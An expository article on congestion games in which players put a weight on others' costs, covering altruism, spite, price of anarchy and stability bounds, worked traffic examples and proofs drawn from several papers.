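# Games in which players weigh others' costs: altruism, spite and group identity

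## What it means to put a weight on another player's cost

Most game theory starts from players who care only about their own results. But people also give money to strangers, and they sometimes pay to make a rival worse off. The usual way to include such motives in a game is to give each player a number r, the weight they put on one unit of another player's cost relative to one unit of their own. A player with r = 0 is selfish, a positive r represents altruism, and a negative r represents spite. Someone with r = 0.2 would accept up to 20 cents of extra cost to spare another player a dollar, and someone with r = −0.2 would pay up to 20 cents to cost another player a dollar.

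*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) shows that a group with a higher r does not always do better. In some symmetric two-player games, both players do better when they are selfish than when they care mildly about each other, and better still when they are spiteful. The effect of a weight therefore has to be worked out, which requires a few definitions.

### Games, equilibria and what they cost

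A game consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player's cost for each combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously. This cost is the player's material cost, meaning the minutes or money the player actually loses. Many authors use payoffs instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could lower their own cost by switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. Such an outcome isn't necessarily good. To measure how good it is, theorists add up all players' material costs and call the sum the social cost.

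*Altruism and Spite in Games* (Schäfer, 2013) gives an example with ten drivers and two parallel roads. The first road takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and the second always takes ten. If all ten drivers take the first road, each spends ten minutes and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a social cost of 100. Another equilibrium has nine drivers on the first road and one on the second, with a social cost of 81 + 10 = 91. The social cost is lowest, at 25 + 50 = 75, when five drivers take each road, but this is not an equilibrium because a driver on the second road could switch and arrive in six minutes.

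The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the optimum, which here is 100/75, or 4/3. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 91/75, or about 1.21. Theorists usually want these ratios for a whole class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of delay, so they take the largest ratio of any game in the class. A price of anarchy of 4/3 for a class therefore means that no equilibrium of any game in it costs more than a third above the optimum. The two-road example is a congestion game, in which players choose resources whose cost rises with the number of users.

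### The formula

A player i with weight r minimises

cᵢ + r × (the sum of the other players' material costs),

where cᵢ is the player's own material cost. The whole expression is the player's perceived cost. Once perceived costs have replaced material ones, the result is an ordinary game again, so the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over unchanged and so do the usual methods of proof. Setting every weight to 0 gives back the selfish equilibria.

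Papers write this preference in several ways, and their parameters are not interchangeable. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) have a player minimise (1 − a) times their own cost plus a times the social cost. The social cost includes the player's own cost, which therefore has a total weight of (1 − a) + a = 1, while everyone else's has a weight of a, so r = a. Caragiannis and colleagues instead use (1 − x) times the player's own cost plus x times the cost of the others. Dividing by 1 − x does not change the player's ranking of strategies, and it leaves a weight of r = x/(1 − x) on the others. An x of 1/3 therefore gives an r of 1/2, and an x of 1/2 gives an r of 1, which means counting a stranger's cost as fully as one's own. Chen and colleagues do not allow r to exceed 1.

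Apt and Schäfer (2011) proved in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that four such formulas are equivalent. In terms of r and the number of players n, they are as follows.

| What the player minimises | Users | Weight r |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − a) × own cost + a × social cost | Chen and colleagues | a |
| (1 − x) × own cost + x × others' costs | Caragiannis and colleagues | x/(1 − x) |
| own cost + α × social cost | Apt and Schäfer | α/(1 + α) |
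| (1 − β) × own cost + (β/n) × social cost | Chen and Kempe | β/(n − (n − 1)β) |

The conversion in the last row depends on the size of the group. A β of 1/2 is an r of 1/3 between two players and an r of 1/11 among ten. Directly comparing results from two papers on "half altruistic" players can therefore mislead, because the players probably put different weights on others' costs.

The weight applies to the other player's material cost, not to their perceived cost, which also includes their concern for others. With two players, this choice makes no difference. Suppose each puts a weight s, strictly between −1 and 1, on the other's perceived cost. Solving the two equations together gives player 1 a perceived cost of (c₁ + s·c₂)/(1 − s²). The denominator is a constant, so this is equivalent to the original formula with r = s. In larger groups, r no longer equals s, but the formula has the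 same form, provided s is small enough.

The formula treats the weight as fixed. Milchtaich points out that it therefore does not cover preferences that depend on what a player believes about the others' intentions, or those in which the weight changes with who is ahead. He also notes that the surprising effects of altruism occur even when r is arbitrarily close to 0. This gives some reason to expect similar effects in the more complicated models, where a linear formula like this one can still be a good approximation when concern for others is weak.

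### A prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which selfish play hurts everyone. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these material costs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A selfish player defects whatever the other does, because 1 is less than 2 and 3 is less than 4. Both defect, and the social cost is 6 when it could have been 4. Now give both players a weight r. The row player's perceived costs become:

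| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2r | 4 + r |
| Defect | 1 + 4r | 3 + 3r |

Cooperating has the lower weighted cost against a cooperator when 2 + 2r < 1 + 4r, and against a defector when 4 + r < 3 + 3r. Both conditions reduce to r > 1/2. Above that threshold, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does, and the social cost drops from 6 to 4.

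When r is below 1/2, altruism does not change what the players do. Two players with r = 0.4 care about each other quite a lot but both still defect, so an observer who saw only this game would take them for egoists. At exactly 1/2, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so all four outcomes are equilibria. The two efficiency measures then differ, because the worst equilibrium has 6/4 times the optimal cost and the best equilibrium is optimal.

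Spite does not change the outcome, because selfish players already defect and spite only makes defecting more attractive. The perceived advantage of defecting is 1 − 2r in both columns, so it grows as r falls, from 1 for a selfish player (r = 0) to 2 at r = −1/2.

The threshold is the same in both columns because, whatever the other player does, cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and saves the other 2. The player should therefore cooperate if r times the benefit exceeds the cost, here if 2r > 1. Apt and Schäfer's threshold for a prisoner's dilemma with n players follows the same rule. If cooperating costs a player c and gives b to every other player, their threshold, converted to r, is c/(b(n − 1)). With b = 2 and c = 1, that is 1/2 for two players but only 1/8 for five, because each cooperator then helps four others.

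### Edgeworth, Hamilton and Ledyard

The formula is much older than the price of anarchy. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) studied how two people bargain when no competitor limits what either can demand. He showed that self-interest alone leaves a range of possible settlements, which he called the contract-curve. In a footnote he supposed that the two feel some sympathy for each other, so that the first maximises P + λΠ, where P is his own utility and Π the other party's, and the second does the same with a coefficient of his own. Edgeworth called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He concluded that sympathy cuts off the ends of the contract-curve without moving the rest, since neither party still wants the settlements that are harshest on the other. As the coefficients rise, the curve shrinks towards the settlement with the greatest total utility. In an appendix he wrote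 that, to such a person, a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction" compared with his own. He thought the fraction would diminish with "social distance".

The biologist W. D. Hamilton arrived at the same expression by asking how natural selection could favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963) he considered a gene that inclines its carrier to help a relative. The gene can spread even though the carrier loses by it, because the relative may carry the gene too. If the relative's gain is k times the helper's loss, selection favours the gene when k > 1/r, where r is their coefficient of relationship. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the gain must be more than twice the loss, and for half-siblings more than four times. Two full siblings in the prisoner's dilemma above would be exactly on the boundary, because helping there gives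 the other player twice what the helper loses.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) introduced the term inclusive fitness for an individual's own fitness plus that of its relatives, each multiplied by their relatedness, r. The algebra is like Edgeworth's, but Edgeworth's λ describes what a person wants, whereas Hamilton's r describes kinship, and the animal need not want anything. In a small population, relatedness can be negative when two animals are less alike than the average pair. Selection can then favour harming the other animal, even at some loss of one's own fitness.

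Chen and colleagues name the economist John Ledyard as perhaps the first to publish a model like theirs, but Edgeworth did so more than a century earlier. Ledyard applied the idea to experiments in the 1990s, when he was reviewing laboratory studies in which subjects in a group of N divide tokens between a private account and a common one. Each token is worth 1 to its owner if kept, but if contributed it pays M, which is less than 1, to every member of the group, including the contributor. Selfish subjects should therefore contribute nothing, but many subjects contributed. Ledyard suggested, among other explanations, that a subject might maximise their own payment plus some fraction of the total paid to the group.

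In terms of r, he contributes if r ≥ (1 − M)/((N − 1)M). This is the same rule as in the prisoner's dilemma, since 1 − M is what the contributor loses and (N − 1)M is what the others gain in total. With M = 0.3, a subject needs a weight of about 0.78 in a group of four, but only about 0.26 in a group of ten. The theory therefore predicts that contributions rise with M and with group size, and that multiplying every payment by the same factor leaves them unchanged. Experimenters could test all three predictions without knowing any subject's r in advance.

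### Who puts a weight on whom

In the simplest case, every player puts the same weight r on every other player's cost. Milchtaich works mostly with such uniform weights, and he interprets a change in r as a comparison between groups or societies with different shared norms, not between individuals in one group.

Weights can also differ by player, which is more realistic, but the game may then have no equilibrium. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) gives an example with two identical roads, on which each driver's delay is 4 with one driver, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. Three of the drivers are selfish, and the fourth has r = 1 and so minimises the social cost. When the drivers split two and two, the social cost is 32. The altruist then moves to the other road, because a split of three and one costs 4 + 27 = 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road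 can now cut their own delay from 9 to 8 by switching roads, which restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. No assignment of drivers to roads is an equilibrium. The paper also shows that a congestion game always has an equilibrium when all players share the same weight between 0 and 1.

Finally, weights can differ by pair, so a player may count some people's costs and ignore others'. Hamilton's relatedness and Edgeworth's fraction, which shrinks with social distance, are both weights of this sort. Schäfer mentions a model in which players care fully about their friends and not at all about anyone else. Separate weights for one's own group and for outsiders are a coarser version of the same thing.

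Theorists judge efficiency by material costs, whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues define both the price of anarchy and the price of stability this way, on the ground that how people perceive costs does not alter how well the system performs. When all n players share the same r, using perceived costs instead would usually make no difference. Their sum is the total material cost multiplied by 1 + r(n − 1), and this factor cancels out of any ratio as long as it is positive. For two players who both have r = −1, the factor is zero, so their perceived costs sum to zero whatever they do. With unequal weights, there is no common factor to cancel. For example, the perceived costs of an altruist with r = 1 and a selfish player sum to the altruist's material cost plus twice the selfish player's, because the altruist's perceived cost includes the selfish player's cost too. Minimising that sum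 would favour the selfish player at the altruist's expense.

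## Theorems on traffic with very many small drivers

When ten drivers share two roads, a driver who switches adds a minute to the trip of everyone on the road they join, but adding or removing one car on a busy motorway changes almost nothing. Theorists model the motorway case with nonatomic games, which treat traffic as a continuous stream of total size 1 in which each driver is a vanishingly small part. If a share x of the traffic takes a road, each driver on it has a delay d(x), so their total delay is x·d(x). The social cost is the sum of these totals over all roads.

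It isn't obvious what a weight on others' costs should do here, because no single driver delays anyone noticeably. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, let each driver count the extra delay they cause to everyone else combined. Suppose there are N drivers. One more car raises the delay on a road by about d′(x)/N, where d′ is the slope of the delay curve. But xN drivers suffer that increase, so the total harm is x·d′(x), however large N is. A driver with weight r therefore perceives the cost of the road as

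d(x) + r·x·d′(x).

On a road whose delay is x, the perceived cost is (1 + r)x. The perceived cost of a route is the sum of the perceived costs of its roads, and traffic is in equilibrium when no driver could switch to a route with a lower perceived cost. The coefficient in this model is already the weight r, so it needs no conversion.

If every driver has r = 1, the equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost, provided that the total loss x·d(x) on each road grows at a rate that never falls as traffic increases. Economists know this result from road pricing, where a toll equal to x·d′(x) makes selfish drivers choose as if r were 1. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that r can also stand for how much a selfish driver minds paying such a toll. The theorems below therefore apply to tolled roads as well as to altruists.

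### One weight for everybody, on any network

Chen and Kempe's most general result is that the price of anarchy is at most 1/r for any r between 0 and 1. It holds for any road network and any set of origins and destinations, under the same mild condition on delays as above. Total delay is therefore at most twice the optimum when r = 1/2 and at most ten times the optimum when r = 0.1. For selfish drivers there is no such limit, because steep enough delay curves can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

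The proof is short. Drivers who share a weight r behave as if they were jointly minimising a single quantity, Φ. For each road, Φ includes the area under the perceived-cost curve d(t) + r·t·d′(t), from no traffic up to the traffic the road carries. The social cost C is an area of the same kind, under the curve d(t) + t·d′(t). The first curve never lies above the second, and never lies below r times the second. So for every possible traffic pattern,

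r·C ≤ Φ ≤ C.

The equilibrium's social cost is at most its Φ divided by r. Since the equilibrium has the smallest Φ, that is at most the optimum's Φ divided by r, which is at most the optimum's social cost divided by r.

Chen and Kempe state the bound for populations in which every driver has a weight of at least r. The proof in the 2014 journal version is for drivers who all have the same weight.

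In *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2021) showed that the limit as the degree grows for polynomial delays, such as x⁴ or x¹⁰, is 1/(r(1 − ln r)). Chen and colleagues had mistakenly taken it to be the bound 1/r. For r = 1/2 the correct limit is about 1.18 instead of 2, and for r = 0.1 it is about 3 instead of 10.

For general delays, though, 1/r is the right number, as a small example shows. A bridge has no delay until 99% of the traffic uses it, after which its delay rises linearly, with slope 100, to one minute at 100%. A detour always takes 51 minutes. With r = 1/2, a driver on the full bridge perceives a cost of 1 + ½ × 100 = 51, so nobody gains by leaving, and the average trip takes one minute. If 1% of the drivers took the detour, the bridge would have no delay and the average would be 0.51 minutes. The ratio is 1.96, and it approaches 2, which is 1/r,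 as the slope increases. Such sudden congestion is extreme, and the polynomial figures are a better guide for smoother delays.

### Straight-line delays, and spite

If every delay is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, the price of anarchy is exactly

4/(3 + 2r − r²).

Chen and Kempe give this formula for negative r as well. A network of two roads attains the value it gives. The first road costs x when a share x of the traffic uses it, and the second always costs 1 + r. A driver perceives the first road as costing (1 + r)x, which is at most 1 + r, so everyone takes the first road and the social cost is 1.

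If a share x of the traffic takes the first road, the social cost is x² + (1 − x)(1 + r), which is smallest at x = (1 + r)/2. The minimum cost is therefore (1 + r)(3 − r)/4 = (3 + 2r − r²)/4, and dividing 1 by it gives the formula.

| Weight r | Cost of second road | Best share on first road | Lowest social cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
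| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the benefit of altruism comes from the first increases in r. Selfish drivers can raise total travel time by up to a third above the optimum, drivers with r = 0.2 by up to about 19%, and drivers with r = 1/2 by up to about 7%. Spite does more harm than altruism does good, and the ratio of worst-case to optimal total travel time grows without limit as r approaches −1. In the first row of the table, all the drivers take a road that is twice as slow as the empty one beside it. Each of them loses half a unit of time by staying, and accepts this because staying delays the others by a full unit in total.

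No linear network does worse than these two roads. To see why, take any road that carries x in equilibrium and y in the optimum, with delay ax + b. Because equilibrium traffic already uses the routes with the lowest perceived cost, the sum over all roads of (y − x) times the perceived cost cannot be negative. Now subtract that product from the road's optimal cost, y(ay + b). What remains is

a(y² − (1 + r)x(y − x)) + bx.

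The part in brackets is smallest at y = (1 + r)x/2, where it equals x²(3 + 2r − r²)/4. So what remains is at least (3 + 2r − r²)/4 times the road's equilibrium cost. Summing over the roads gives the bound. The algebra requires only r > −1, so it also covers spite, although Chen and colleagues consider only weights from 0 to 1 in their 2014 paper.

The table compares different networks, since the second road changes with r. On a fixed pair of roads costing x and 1, spite has no effect, because selfish drivers already all take the first road. Altruism does help there. Milchtaich proved that in these games, raising r from 0 towards 1 never increases the social cost of a given network, as long as everyone's weight rises together.

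### Drivers with different weights

Hoefer and Skopalik showed that a game with a few large players may have no equilibrium when their weights are unequal. Chen and Kempe proved that traffic with very many small drivers always has one, even with infinitely many different weights. Their proof relies on a general theorem about games with a continuum of players and does not provide a way to find the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues knew of no algorithm for finding it, even with only two weights in the population.

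There can also be more than one equilibrium. If two identical roads each carry half the traffic, swapping drivers between them gives another equilibrium. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) studied a mixture of selfish drivers and altruistic self-driving cars with r = 1. They proved that if every road has a delay of the form kxⁿ + b with the same n, equilibria can differ only in which drivers use which roads, so the total traffic on each road and the social cost are the same in all of them. They also showed that, with convex delays, self-driving cars that each choose altruistically produce the same traffic pattern as a fleet whose operator minimises the social cost.

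On parallel roads, each driver picks one of several roads from the same origin to the same destination. Chen and Kempe found that if delays are convex, the price of anarchy in this setting is at most 1 divided by the average weight r. So if half the drivers have r = 1 and half are selfish, the total delay is at most twice the optimum, the same guarantee as when everyone has r = 1/2.

If more is known about the delays, the bound can be tightened by averaging the reciprocals of the price of anarchy across the population. With linear delays, the half-and-half population has a bound of 1/(½ × ¾ + ½ × 1), or about 1.14, while a uniform population with r = 1/2 has a bound of 1.07. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a given average, this bound is weakest when the population contains only saints and egoists, and strongest when everyone is alike.

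That ranking applies to guarantees, and particular networks can reverse it. Gupta and Banerjee (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic*, worked out the case of two roads costing x and 1. The selfish drivers all take the first road. An altruist with r = 1 perceives that road as costing 2x, and so avoids it once half the traffic is there. As long as the selfish share s is at most 1/2, traffic splits evenly, which is the optimum. For larger s, the ratio is (4/3)(1 − s + s²). When three-quarters of the drivers are selfish, the ratio is only 1.08, so the altruistic quarter removes three-quarters of the waste. If everyone had r = 1/2, two-thirds of the traffic would take the first road, and the ratio would be 1.04. A population split evenly between selfish drivers and altruists does better, with a ratio of exactly 1, though its altruists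 spend twice as long on the road as its selfish drivers.

The average-weight result doesn't extend to networks in general. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Bonifaci and others that implies that, for any share of altruists below 100%, there are networks on which the equilibrium is arbitrarily far from the optimum. This can happen even when all drivers have the same origin and destination.

### When altruists make traffic worse

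A population with some altruists might be far from the optimum and still do better than selfish drivers on the same network. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) compares the two directly. The perversity index is the social cost with a mixed population divided by the social cost on the same network when everyone is selfish, taken for the worst network in a class. An index of 1 means that altruists never increase the social cost on any network in the class.

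Brown studied series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. A share s of the drivers is selfish and the rest have r = 1. For linear delays, the index is 1 + s when s is at most 1/2 and 2 − s when s is larger. The harm is greatest at an even split, where the index is 1.5, and disappears when nearly all drivers are of one type. For polynomial delays of degree p, the maximum index is 1 + p/2.

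The figure of 1.5 is larger than 4/3, the worst ratio of selfish traffic to the optimum with linear delays. This is the sense in which Brown's title calls partial altruism "worse". The two numbers come from different networks and have different denominators, so they do not imply that a mixed population usually does worse than a selfish one.

A small network shows how the harm arises. A thousand vehicles, 500 cars and 500 lorries, cross a city by one of three roads:

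- The tunnel always takes 11 minutes, but lorries may not use it.
- The main street takes one minute for every 50 vehicles on it.
- The ring road always takes 19 minutes.

If everyone is selfish, all the lorries and 50 of the cars take the main street, and the other 450 cars take the tunnel. Every trip takes 11 minutes.

If the lorry drivers now have a weight of 1, a lorry driver on the main street takes 11 minutes and delays the others by about 11 minutes in total. The perceived cost is therefore about 22, against 19 for the ring road, so the lorry driver switches to the ring road. The main street is then slightly faster than the tunnel, so a car driver switches from the tunnel to the main street, and the next lorry driver faces the same choice. This continues until all the cars are on the main street, taking 10 minutes, all the lorries are on the ring road, taking 19, and the tunnel is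 empty. No lorry driver wants to return, since the main street would still have a perceived cost of 20.

The average trip now takes 14.5 minutes instead of 11, which is 32% longer. Each car driver saves one minute and each lorry driver loses eight. Every lorry driver correctly calculated the effect of leaving if everyone else kept to their routes, but did not account for selfish drivers filling the space. If the car drivers had a weight of 1 too, most of them would stay in the tunnel, and the average would be about 10.5 minutes.

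The harm also appears suddenly. If the weight is below 8/11 (about 0.73), the lorry drivers stay on the main street and nothing changes. Just above 8/11, the average jumps to 14.6 minutes.

As the tunnel's time approaches 10 minutes and the ring road's approaches 20, the ratio approaches 1.5. Brown's example uses these limiting values. Drivers in it are indifferent between the roads, and the bad outcome depends on how they break ties. The version with 11 and 19 minutes has no ties, so the effect does not depend on how drivers break them.

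There is more reason to doubt that 1.5 is the most harm possible. Brown's proof uses a lemma from earlier work by Sekar and others, which says that selfish drivers on a series-parallel network lose no time when other drivers become altruistic. The lemma can fail if the two types may use different roads, which Brown's model allows. Suppose that half the traffic is selfish and can use only a road costing 1 + x, while the other half can choose between that road and one costing 4x. If everyone is selfish, the first road carries 0.6 of the traffic and costs 1.6. If the drivers who have a choice put a weight of 1 on others' costs, it carries 0.7 and costs 1.7, so the selfish drivers are worse off. The social cost still falls, from 1.6 to 1.55, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem. But the proof does not show that the harm is at most 1.5 when access is unequal.

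### Why a later theorem points the other way

Hill and Brown (2024) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Their theorem covers the same kind of network and the same two types of driver, but it also requires that both types be allowed on every road and that every possible route on the map be open.

The proof compares two populations that are identical except that one has slightly fewer altruists, and shows that the social cost is never higher in the population with more altruists. This comparison can be repeated in small steps until the population is entirely selfish, so Brown's index is 1 under these conditions.

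Each condition matters. The lorries violate the first because they cannot use the tunnel. If they could, altruistic lorry drivers would take it, the cars would take the main street, and the average travel time would be 10.5 minutes, which is better than the 11 minutes with selfish drivers.

The second condition excludes a hidden form of Braess's paradox, in which an additional road slows everybody down. In Hill and Brown's example, two units of traffic go through two stages, with a choice of two roads in each, or take a bypass. Suppose each stage has a congestible road, which costs x when it carries x units of traffic, and a constant road, which costs 1, while the bypass costs 3. Drivers may combine the roads in any way except by taking both constant ones. If all drivers are selfish, each takes one congestible and one constant road, and the social cost is 4. If half of them become altruists,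 the remaining selfish drivers take both congestible roads, at a cost of 2, and the altruists can end up on the bypass, at a cost of 3, which raises the total to 5. Allowing drivers to take both constant roads removes the harm, because the altruists could then do so at a cost of 2.

The theorems about mixed populations differ as follows.

| | Average weight: Chen and Kempe | Possible harm: Brown | No harm: Hill and Brown |
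|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Parallel roads | Series-parallel | Series-parallel |
| Access | Everyone may use every road | Each type may have its own set of routes | Everyone may use every possible route |
| Delays | Convex | Convex, with a limit on steepness | Polynomials with no negative coefficients |
| Weights | Any mixture from 0 to 1 | Only 0 and 1 | Only 0 and 1 |
| Compared with | The optimum | The same network with only selfish drivers | The same network with slightly fewer altruists |
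| Result | Ratio at most 1/(average r) | Ratio up to 1.5 for linear delays | Social cost never higher |

The no-harm theorem is the most reassuring of the three, but its conditions are strict. A single link joining the middles of two parallel routes stops a network from being series-parallel, and most city maps have many such links. Brown cites earlier work with Marden showing that on some more complicated networks altruists do harm even when every driver can use every route.

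Yi and Wei therefore start from one given network instead of a class of networks. They derive conditions under which adding cars with r = 1 lowers its social cost, raises it or leaves it unchanged. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some networks may meet none of them. A rule that works without knowledge of the network seems impossible. Brown and Marden proved that, when drivers respond to tolls to different degrees, any rule designed without that knowledge must make some networks worse if it improves others.

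## Theorems on games with a finite number of players

In a game with a finite number of players, which game theorists call atomic, one player who changes roads can make another player's trip noticeably longer. If delays are linear, drivers with r = 1 in a continuous stream of traffic always reach the lowest possible social cost, but a finite number of players with r = 1 may settle on an outcome whose social cost is three times the optimum. Selfish players never do worse than two and a half times the optimum, so the guarantee is weaker for altruists.

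### What joining a road costs the others

Suppose a road has delay ax + b when x players use it, and m other players are already there. A player who joins pays a(m + 1) + b and adds a to the delay of each of the m others. With a weight of r, the perceived cost is

a(m + 1) + b + r·a·m = a(1 + (1 + r)m) + b.

An altruist therefore chooses like a selfish player who counts every other user as 1 + r users. At r = 1/2, for example, an altruist treats four other cars on a road as six.

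A player's strategy can be a whole set of roads, such as a route through a network. For such games with linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that the price of anarchy for players who share a weight r between 0 and 1 is

(5 + 4r)/(2 + r).

This is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at r = 1/2 and 3 at r = 1. For players who care more about others than about themselves, it is 2 + r.

### How altruists get stuck

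Chen and colleagues found a game with only three players that attains the bound. At r = 1, each player has a home bridge with delay 2x and a home gate with delay x. A player's short route uses their own bridge and gate. The long route uses both of the other players' bridges and one of their gates. Player 1 uses player 2's gate, player 2 uses player 3's, and player 3 uses player 1's.

| Who takes the short route | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Social cost |
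|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Player 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Everybody | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Selfish players would not stay on the long routes. Player 1 would switch to save one minute, player 2 would then save four by switching too, and player 3 would save seven. Player 1's switch delays player 3 by a minute at first. Player 3 would accept that delay in exchange for the seven minutes saved later, but each player judges a move as if everyone else will stay put, so an altruistic player 1 with r = 1 sees no benefit in switching.

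Player 1 is indifferent in this example. If each short route had an extra fixed delay of 0.1, player 1 would prefer to stay, and the ratio would still be 27/9.3, or about 2.9.

When everyone has r = 1, an equilibrium is any outcome whose social cost no single player can lower. In continuous traffic with linear delays, only the optimum meets this condition, because from any other outcome a tiny shift towards the optimum lowers the social cost, which gives some driver a reason to switch. With a finite number of players, each player has to move as a whole, and an equilibrium may not be optimal because lowering the social cost can require several players to move.

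### The proof of the upper bound

The proof that no linear game does worse has four steps. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden named proofs of this kind smoothness arguments, and Chen and colleagues adapted his definition to altruists.

It is enough to consider roads whose delay equals the number of players on them. Three such roads in a row are equivalent to one road with three times the delay, and private roads, one for each player, can replace a fixed delay. Let x be the number of players on a road in the equilibrium and y the number in the optimum. The social costs of the equilibrium and the optimum are then the sums of x² and y² over all roads.

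1. No player gains by switching to the route they would take in the optimum. On the equilibrium route, each road has a perceived cost of 1 + (1 + r)(x − 1). On the other route, it is at most 1 + (1 + r)x.

2. Add up these conditions for all players. A road's equilibrium cost appears once for each of its x users, and its cost as an alternative once for each of its y users. After some rearranging,

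   sum of x² ≤ sum of [y + (1 + r)xy + rx − rx²].

3. The mixed term xy belongs to neither social cost, so the proof has to bound it by a combination of the two. For all whole numbers x and y, the expression in brackets is at most

   (5 + 4r)/3 × y² + (1 − r)/3 × x².

4. If C is the equilibrium's social cost and C* the optimum's, this gives 3C ≤ (5 + 4r)C* + (1 − r)C. Moving the last term to the left gives C ≤ (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) × C*.

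The third step depends on players being indivisible. When y = 1, the gap between the two sides is (1 + 2r)(x − 1)(x − 2)/3, which is negative only for x between 1 and 2. It is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, the loads in the three-player game. Each gate has one user in both outcomes, while each bridge has two users in the equilibrium and one in the optimum.

The proof compares each player's choice with only one alternative, so it also covers players who never reach an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that the same bound holds for the average social cost over repeated plays of a game, provided each player's average perceived cost is no higher than any fixed route would have given them.

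### The best equilibrium improves

Altruism can make both bad and good outcomes stable, because an altruist may reject a move that a selfish player would make. In the optimum, for example, a selfish player may be able to save a minute by delaying others by three, but an altruist won't do it.

Chen and colleagues proved that with linear delays the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + r). As in continuous traffic, players with a common weight behave as if they were jointly minimising a single quantity Φ, so the outcome with the smallest Φ is an equilibrium. Φ lies between (1 + r)/2 times the social cost and the social cost itself, so the social cost of that equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + r) times the optimum. The bound of 1/r for continuous traffic has a similar proof, but it applies to every equilibrium, because there they all minimise Φ. In the three-player game, by contrast, the long routes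 are an equilibrium that does not minimise Φ.

Kleer and Schäfer (2017) found the exact price of stability, (√3 + 1)/(√3 + r), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*. Their proof uses both the comparison of Φ and the no-gain conditions. The table lists the price of stability and the price of anarchy, including their values at one negative weight that matters below.

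| Weight r | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −0.375 | 2.155 | 2.013 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.224 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Altruism thus makes it more important which equilibrium the players reach. A higher weight on others' costs helps if something steers the players to the best equilibrium, but it may keep them in a bad one if they start there.

### Mild spite lowers the worst case

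Kleer and Schäfer study players who perceive the load that others put on a road as multiplied by a factor. In the standard model the factor is 1, so five other users count as five. They found that the price of anarchy is lowest when the factor is about 0.625, where it is 2.155, compared with 2.5 in the standard model.

This factor is 1 + r by the formula for perceived cost, so the best weight is about −0.375, which is mild spite. Kleer and Schäfer do not need to assume ill will, though, because a selfish player who pays a fixed toll worth 0.6 minutes on a road with delay x ranks routes exactly as the mildly spiteful player does, as long as the toll does not count towards the social cost. An earlier paper on tolls had already reached 2.155, and Kleer and Schäfer showed that no other factor does better.

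Spite helps because it makes players more willing to use crowded roads. In the three-player game with a delay of x on the bridges, selfish players can be in equilibrium on the long routes, at a social cost of 15 instead of 6, because two others are already on each player's home bridge. The perceived cost is 5 + 2r on the long route and 5 + 3r on the short one, so any negative r makes the short route more attractive and removes this equilibrium.

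This result concerns the worst game in a very large class, so it is a poor argument for spite in general. With r = −0.375, even the best equilibrium can cost about twice the optimum. If each player picks one road from the same list, this weight raises the price of anarchy from 1.33 to 1.90.

Stronger spite raises the price of anarchy further. Kleer and Schäfer gave a lower bound of 4/((1 + r)(3 − r)), which equals the formula for continuous traffic, 4/(3 + 2r − r²). This bound is about 10 at r = −0.9 and grows without limit as r approaches −1. Kleer and Schäfer left open the exact price of anarchy for weights below −0.375. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (Schröder, 2020) supplied the missing upper bound, so the exact price of anarchy is now known for every level of altruism and spite.

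### Other kinds of game

How the worst case responds to altruism depends on the game, as the results that Chen and colleagues proved or collected show.

| Game | Price of anarchy | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with linear delays | (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Sharing a fixed cost among n players | n/(1 − r) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
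| One resource each from the same list, linear delays | 4/(3 + r) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

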